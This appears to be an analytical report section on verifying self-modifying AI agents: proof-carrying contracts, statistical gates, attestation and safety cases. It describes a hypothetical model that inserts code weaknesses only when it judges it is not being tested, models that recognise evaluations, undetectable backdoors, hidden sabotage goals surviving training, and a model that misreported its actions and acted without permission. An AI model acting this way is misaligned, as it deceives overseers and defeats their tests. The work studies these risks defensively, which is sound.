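Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require a proof for every action. The parties write a contract that sets precise conditions, such as a spending limit. Before each tool call, the agent has to prove that the conditions will hold throughout the call. The checker works out the statement to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. In simplified form, the statement is

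for every s′: if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

where s is the state before the call, i is the input to the call, D(i, s, s′) means that the call could lead to state s′, and C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the contract. If the agent can see only part of the state, the proof has to cover every s that fits what it sees.

Suppose the spending limit is €2,000 and the agent has already spent €1,400. The next booking costs €550, plus a fee of up to €40. The total can't exceed €1,990, so the agent can prove the booking is allowed. If the fee could reach €60, the total could reach €2,010, and there would be no valid proof, even if the fee was usually €10.

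Ciliberto and colleagues had purchases and documents in mind, but installing a new harness could also be a tool call. The contract might require every new version to leave the log and the list of permitted websites unchanged. A proof would apply only to the version the agent started from, so if the gate installed another edit in the meantime, the agent would have to prove its statement again for the changed harness.

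The guarantee covers any agent, even a hostile one, but it depends on seven assumptions. For example, the checker must accept only valid proofs, D must include everything that could happen, and the checker's records must match the world. The most important assumption for self-modification is that the agent is isolated, so that it can act only through checked calls. If the agent could also edit the log through an unprotected file, a valid proof about an installation wouldn't keep the log intact.

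Ciliberto and colleagues suggest isolating the agent in a container or a small virtual machine that has no access to the checker's memory and no network connection, except perhaps to the company that supplies the model. Both parties would use remote attestation to confirm which checker is running. (They call the checker's system the Airlock, but it is unrelated to the Airlock machine of Abdollahi and colleagues.) The protection that the proofs provide depends on the hardware, because somebody who can alter the checker's memory could make it accept a change without a proof.

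Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean but leave a practical evaluation to later work. It is therefore unclear how often an agent would find its proofs in time, or how much useful work it would get done. They want future tests to count completed tasks as well as violations, since a checker that rejects every call would never allow a violation.

### What no procedure can decide

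Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

A short argument shows why. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program will ever delete the log. Take any calculation that doesn't touch the log, and add a last line that deletes it. The combined program deletes the log only if the calculation finishes, so the detector would also tell us whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. (Real computers have finite memory, so in principle somebody could go through all their possible states, but there are far too many.)

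The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every safe edit and rejects every harmful one, but a gate can still reject every edit the agent hasn't proved safe. Such a gate only has to check whether a given proof is valid, not whether the edit is safe, and checking a proof always takes a finite number of steps.

The gate will refuse some safe edits. Suppose an edit deletes the log only if it finds an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists, so the gate has to refuse the edit, even though it may well be harmless. The agent can get around this by removing the line that deletes the log. Ordinary harness code rarely depends on unsolved mathematics, and the agent can write it so that the proof is easy.

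Weights are a more serious problem. When a system such as SEAL retrains itself, nobody knows how to prove that a large model with the new weights will refuse harmful requests. The agent also can't restructure billions of weights to make the proof easier, as it could with code. A gate that required such a proof would block every weight update.

### Whether a checker can approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a difficulty for agents that use proofs to approve their own successors. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a logical system T, that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that building it is safe. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument. It could argue that the successor acts only on what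 T proves, and that whatever T proves is true.

The trouble is that the agent can't prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement φ,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

The agent's theory T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T already proves the statement. For example, if T proved that a proof of 0 = 1 in T would make 0 = 1 true, T would also prove 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker logic, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

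A checker that never changes avoids most of this difficulty. Later edits have to pass the same checker, so the new harness doesn't decide which of them are safe. The agent has to prove only something about the code it is submitting, such as that it doesn't alter the log, and not that the new version will reason correctly. Nobody needs a proof in T that T is reliable, because the people who chose the checker decided to trust T.

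The difficulty comes back if the agent tries to replace the checker. It could still justify a faster checker with the same logic by proving that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. It couldn't justify a checker with a stronger logic this way, so people would have to approve that change. The difficulty also comes back if the stated property depends on the successor's own judgement, such as "every action it decides to take will be safe".

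### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to extend proofs from programs to the machines that run them. They propose provably compliant hardware, designed to obey a formal contract, for instance by running only software with the required proof. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. AI systems could write the programs and find the proofs, and people would have to trust only the checker. They also hope that researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be easier to verify than weights.

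Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about a machine is a proof about a model of the machine. Models of complicated physical systems, especially living things, are approximate. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions completely. Proving that a system won't cause harm would also require a precise definition of harm.

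The attacks on TEEs support his point about models. A proof that AMD's SEV-SNP keeps out the host would probably have assumed that the security processor's writes reach memory. Fabricked blocked those writes, so the proof could have been flawless and still given no protection.

One reply is that a proof can cover a range of possible outcomes without predicting which will occur. In the booking example, the agent didn't know the fee, so it used the highest possible one. Similarly, Ciliberto and colleagues allow their model to include events that never occur, provided it includes all those that do. This works when the possibilities are limited. If the model had to allow for everything an attacker with physical access might do to the memory, the agent could prove very little.

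They also record who is responsible for each assumption and what evidence supports it. With this record, the parties know what to inspect, and which proofs to distrust if an assumption fails, though the assumptions may still be false.

Instead of defining harm in general, the company can choose narrower properties, such as "the new harness contacts no new websites". But narrow conditions can leave out something important. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so an agent could satisfy every condition and still arrange a useless trip. Writing down alignment itself as such a condition is a separate, harder problem, and it may not be possible.

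Dickson's objections are convincing against any claim to have proved that an AI system will do no harm in the world. They are much weaker against a proof that an edit leaves the permissions unchanged, because that is a claim about code. The proof still depends on the processor running the code correctly, but so does every other security measure on the machine.

### Tests and the accumulation of error

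The gate has to rely on tests for weight updates and for claims that a change improves performance. Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The gate runs the current and proposed versions on newly drawn tasks, and it accepts the change only if a result that good would be unlikely for a change that didn't help. A layer that the agent can't modify contains the test program, controls access to the test data and keeps the record of earlier tests.

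A test can give the wrong answer, and small risks add up. Suppose that each change has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and getting through. If the changes are independent, the chance of admitting at least one harmful change out of n is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance of accepting at least one harmful change is about 9.5% for 100 changes and 63% for 1,000, so a company that considers 1,000 changes a day would probably accept a harmful one on the first day.

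Wu and colleagues deal with this by setting an error budget for the whole run. Let δ be the largest acceptable chance of ever admitting a change that doesn't help, and let αₖ be the chance of error allowed in the k-th test. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the αₖ, even if the changes aren't independent, so it stays within δ if the αₖ add up to at most δ. With a budget of 5% for 1,000 changes, each test could have an error chance of 0.005%.

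If nobody knows how many changes there will be, the gate can use

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most of the terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds δ. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth gets 0.045% and the thousandth gets 0.000005%.

A stricter test needs more evidence. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues show that the gate will accept a real improvement of size μ with a probability of at least 1 − β if the number of tasks n satisfies

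n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

The table applies this to an improvement of 5 percentage points, with a 90% chance of accepting it.

| Error allowed for this change | Tasks that are enough |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 8,400 |
| 0.005% (an equal share for each of 1,000 changes) | About 17,400 |
| 0.000005% (the thousandth change, if the total is unknown) | About 25,200 |

More efficient tests can use fewer tasks, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's run tested each agent on at most 200. With 200 tasks and an allowed error of 0.005%, the formula guarantees a 90% chance of acceptance only for improvements of about 47 percentage points or more.

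If the number of tasks can't grow, the gate misses improvements instead. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a test with at most 512 observations would accept a real improvement of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. It accepted the improvement 28.7% of the time when the allowed error was 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter limit for the tenth change. At that stricter limit, no test with that much data could accept the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

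The same researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. In 76.5% of the runs, a gate that relied on eight quick comparisons admitted at least one change that didn't help. The gate with an error budget admitted none and ended with slightly better settings, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate that allowed a 5% error in every test also admitted none, and it needed fewer evaluations than the one with the budget. The experiment therefore supports careful testing, but it doesn't justify the extra evaluations that a budget for the whole run requires.

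*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on agents that edited their own harnesses for 30 rounds. The table shows averages over three benchmarks and two models.

| Gate | What it limits | Gain in score (percentage points) | Accepted changes that didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: accept any higher score | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% |
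| PACE | The chance of error in each test | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, Hoeffding test | The chance of any error in the run | 2.8 | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues, Bernstein test | The chance of any error in the run | 0 | None accepted |
| TRUST | The share of bad changes among those accepted | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two gates with a budget for the whole run were safe mainly because they accepted almost nothing. One accepted three changes across all its runs, and the other accepted none. Gao and colleagues' TRUST is more lenient because it allows some bad changes as long as they remain a small share of the total. Each change it accepts allows it to use its error budget more freely on later ones.

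TRUST's guarantee is much looser than its results. With the settings in this experiment, it allows an expected 30% of accepted changes to be bad, and it counts a change as bad only if the score drops by at least 10 percentage points. Five changes that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, and none would count as bad. This may be a reasonable risk for a question-answering agent, whose developers can go back to an earlier version. It is a poor rule for edits to security code, where one bad change may be enough to compromise the system. For those edits, the company should limit the chance of accepting even one bad change, although it would lose many improvements.

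An error budget also needs a record that can't be rolled back. Wu and colleagues require the gate to set aside part of the budget before it receives a test's results, and to keep that record after a restart. If the company could restore the old record after every failed test and try again with new tasks, a useless change could have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even with an allowed error of 5%. A version counter in a firmware TPM can also be rolled back, so the company should keep the record on a separate machine.

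Even a properly run test measures only average performance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit rare but catastrophic losses. If a new version misbehaves on one input in a million, 25,000 random tasks have only about a 2.5% chance of including such an input. An agent that wanted to hide a harmful edit could make it take effect on a date next year, so tests run today would never trigger it.

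## Why an intact boundary does not show alignment

Suppose the hardware has no flaws, so nobody can read the approval gate's memory, forge an attestation report or turn back a version counter. The regulator then knows exactly which files the company's agent started with. To conclude that the agent is safe, the regulator also has to accept five premises:

1. The version the hardware measured is the version somebody evaluated.
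2. The evaluation would have revealed misalignment.
3. The system behaves in use as it did under test.
4. Later changes preserve that behaviour.
5. The actions the system may take can't add up to serious harm.

Hardware helps a good deal in matching the measured version to the evaluated one. It gives much less support to the other premises.

### Two systems with valid reports

Suppose the company runs two systems, A and B, with the same harness, loader, permissions and approval gate. Their weights differ, but both sets passed the same tests, and the approvers signed both. A does the work people give it. B does too, except that its weights also encode an unwanted aim. B writes good code under test, but leaves a subtle weakness in its code when it predicts with high confidence that the code will go into real use.

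The regulator asks both systems for an attestation report. Each report has a valid signature, the right nonce and measurements that match the approved list. The hashes of the weights differ, but this doesn't show whether the systems have different aims, because the hashes would differ just as much if B's weights were a copy of A's with one number rounded. If the reports cover only the harness, their measurements are identical.

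Such an aim could arise without anyone planting it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI expects scheming to emerge because training makes models trade off competing objectives.

The thought experiment shows only that a flawless report is compatible with both systems, not how common systems like B are or how easily somebody would notice one.

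### Tying a test result to a running system

An agent that edits its own harness may replace the evaluated version within hours. The company's gate therefore ties each set of test scores to one version. Outsiders can get a similar assurance. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on attestable audits, which prove to users that the model they are talking to has passed an audit. Property-based attestation does much the same with an evaluator's certificate.

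The match can still be incomplete. The test machine might start the new version with an empty notes folder, while the running agent has months of notes that affect its behaviour. The company can include the notes in the test, but it then has to repeat the test as the notes grow. If the company rents the model from another firm, it can't measure the weights itself and has to trust that firm.

A company that closes these gaps can establish the premise, and it could hardly do so without attestation.

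### Proof that a guardrail ran

Proof-of-guardrail, a system by Jin and colleagues, shows that proving a program's identity leaves much else unproven. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it classes as unsafe. Someone who uses another developer's agent can't see whether it has one. In this system, the developer puts a public guardrail in a TEE and then loads the agent, whose code stays secret. For each answer, the TEE signs the guardrail's measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the answer, so the user can check that the answer passed through that guardrail.

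Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent using GPT-5.1. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the answer in 100, and verification detected every change. Generating and checking answers took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and signing a report took about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could have run the agent.

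The content-safety guardrail did not work nearly as well as the proof. On the public dataset ToxicChat, it flagged only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of all the examples it flagged were harmless. Out of 1,000 unsafe examples like these, about 460 would get through, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and try misleading answers until one passes. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, which might bypass the guardrail if it found a way to run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. The system does stop a developer from claiming to use a guardrail that never runs, which is useful if other evidence shows that the guardrail is good.

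### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Better tests would catch more, but some models have faults that no practical test can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval program. The program is accurate, but the firm has added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when the input contains a secret pattern. The firm could sell applicants a service that slightly alters the amount they ask for, so that the program always approves the loan.

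"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. Attestation also relies on signatures that nobody can forge, so a regulator who trusts attestation has little reason to reject this result.

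A tester who can examine the model's internals might still find that backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that stays hidden even from somebody who has the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof that this backdoor stays hidden covers only two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't extend to modern language models, which are far more complicated. It also assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

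Both constructions need a malicious trainer. For the company, that could be an employee or an agent that trains its own successor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers and demand proof that the training ran correctly. A TEE could do roughly that by running a fixed training program on recorded data, with random numbers the agent can't influence. But Goldwasser and colleagues add that their remedy suits a trainer who supplies only computing power, and is considerably harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise.

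Defenders have better prospects against backdoors that enter through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

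The defender first has to obtain the examples. A gate that archives all training data would have them, but the archive wouldn't show which ones were poisoned. A system such as SEAL also writes whole training examples, not just labels, so Kaneko's proof may not cover it.

Some unwanted aims may still be detectable despite these results. If B's aim arose by accident, nobody designed it to be hard to find, and a good investigator might see traces of it in the weights or in B's written reasoning. But a regulator can't treat clean test results as proof that a system has no unwanted aim.

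### Models that recognise tests

B needs no secret key if it can tell a test from real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to apply written rules against covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for the task. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

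After the training, the models also remarked more often that they were being tested. The share of samples with such a remark rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate run that trained only capabilities, it rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. When the researchers removed these remarks from o3's chain of thought, covert actions increased, and when they inserted them, covert actions decreased. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. On conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured this differently and warns against a direct comparison.

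Some newer models recognise tests more often but mention it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models, which were asked after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 also doesn't always say so when it recognises a test.

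*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and deployment prompts in all six models it examined. A company that only searches its agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss many cases where the agent recognizes one.

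A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. EvalDetectBench measures only the ability, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. Moderate recognition also distorts the results less than people might fear. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p when it takes a situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share d of the tests, they will show a rate of

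m = (1 − d) × p

If d is 45.5%, the true rate is about 1.8 times the measured rate. At 90% it is 10 times the measured rate, and at 99% it is 100 times. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is. B would be harder to catch than this formula suggests, because it could wait until it was almost certain its code would go into use.

The gate's isolated test machine limits the damage a bad version can do, but it also makes the test look unlike real work, which makes it easier for the version to recognize the test. Replaying recorded tasks with imitation websites and passwords would make the test more realistic.

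Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Model Organism* describes an experiment with a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to its code only during tests. Steering the model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with deployment made it add them less often. The researchers knew which behaviour to look for, whereas the company wouldn't know what B was hiding.

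### Behaviour after further changes

A system that behaves well everywhere may stop doing so after its next modification. Apollo Research reports that o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after additional training in skills such as coding. That was still far below the original 8.7%, so this one round of training did little harm.

A self-modifying system could go through hundreds of rounds. The rate would pass 8.7% after 17 rounds if each one added half a percentage point, or after four if each one multiplied the rate by the same factor as the first. The experiment doesn't show whether either pattern would occur, and the rate might level off.

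Unwanted aims can also survive training meant to remove them. In another experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then gave it the training against covert actions. That training largely suppressed the goal, but further probing found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can persist when the client trains the model further. These cases are artificial, but they suggest that ordinary updates could weaken good behaviour while leaving a bad aim in place.

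The company can evaluate every version afresh and keep the old ones. That is better than assuming good behaviour carries over, but each evaluation has the weaknesses already described, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of versions.

### Permitted actions that add up

The company might argue that alignment doesn't matter if the agent has no permission to do anything dangerous. This can be right for a narrow task. An agent that sorts photographs into folders, with no network access and a backup of every file, can do little harm whatever its aims.

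Useful agents usually have wider permissions. Airlock does not protect against misuse of services the agent is allowed to use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a paper on managing the access rights of AI systems, points out that individually authorised steps can together produce an outcome that nobody approved. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records, write reports and email the company's partners. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let it send customers' data to outsiders.

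A gate can limit both single actions and running totals for anything it can count, such as money, files or messages. Code quality is much harder to measure. Each weakness in B's code may look like an ordinary mistake, but several together might let an intruder in. The company also can't withdraw B's permission to deliver code, because delivering code is B's job.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before any model passes a set capability threshold.

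### How developers judge alignment today

No single measurement settles whether a model is aligned, so developers combine many tests into a written argument. One such argument is the safety case, which comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

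In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. If they do, it considers it only somewhat likely that its safeguards, which include sandboxing, security for the weights and reviews of code changes, would prevent a catastrophe. This part of the argument therefore relies more on the absence of misalignment than on containment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

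The overall risk rating can change even when the models' files don't. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low, because the company was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

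Outside scrutiny of the August argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

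*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of how an earlier model was assessed, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of these safety cases as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking a run, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers could each veto a run.

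OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi is unsure safety cases would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in alignment tests. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI knew which model it was testing, so attestation would have added nothing to that decision.

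### What isolation is worth without alignment

All these assessments depend on knowing which system is running. If the company could replace the weights unnoticed, a regulator could read a thorough evaluation and learn nothing about the service people use. An outsider who doesn't trust the company therefore needs attestation, though it isn't sufficient.

Isolation also reduces the damage a misaligned system can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gets broader access. It also says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The reason for combining them is easy to see if we write the risk as

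P(serious harm) = P(misaligned) × P(serious harm if misaligned)

counting only harm that comes from misalignment. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is misaligned and, if it is, a 50% chance that it causes serious harm. The risk is 2.5%. If isolation lowers the 50% to 10%, the risk falls to 0.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent's aims.

Protected records help after something has gone wrong. If an engineer found one of B's weaknesses, a log that B couldn't edit would show what else B had written, and the company could check all of it. OpenAI goes further, proposing that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated or graded for other models. This matters especially for self-modification, because B might have helped train its successor.

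Isolation can also allow time to stop and reverse a change. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, using a control built into the systems that run its models. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a breach of network isolation in September.

Somebody has to notice a problem before ordering a stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But B's weaknesses might go undetected for months, and a quick stop would not fix code that customers had already installed.

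### Whether a strong boundary encourages more risk

A company that trusts its boundary may decide to run systems it would otherwise have held back. In the example above, isolation reduced the risk from 2.5% to 0.5%. If the company then felt confident enough to run an agent with a 25% chance of being misaligned, the risk would be 2.5% again. Other safety equipment can also lead people to take more chances because they feel better protected.

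The evidence that this happens with AI is indirect. In August, OpenAI kept many workloads paused until it could move them to environments that met a stricter security standard, so what could run depended partly on the strength of the boundary. That is a reasonable policy for research, since developers have to run a model somewhere to find out whether it is misaligned, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first. It also didn't treat a better boundary as enough, because it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a developer can refuse to release a model for reasons unrelated to containment.

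Companies that sell agents are probably more tempted than laboratories that study them to treat a valid attestation as evidence of alignment. Customers can check an attestation report in milliseconds, whereas an argument about alignment may run to dozens of pages and reach an uncertain conclusion. Jin and colleagues worry that users will mistake a valid proof that a guardrail ran for evidence that the agent is safe.

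The company could guard against this by using a stronger boundary to justify more testing but not wider permissions. It would then need new evidence about an agent's behaviour before giving the agent access to customers' systems, however good its attestation reports were.
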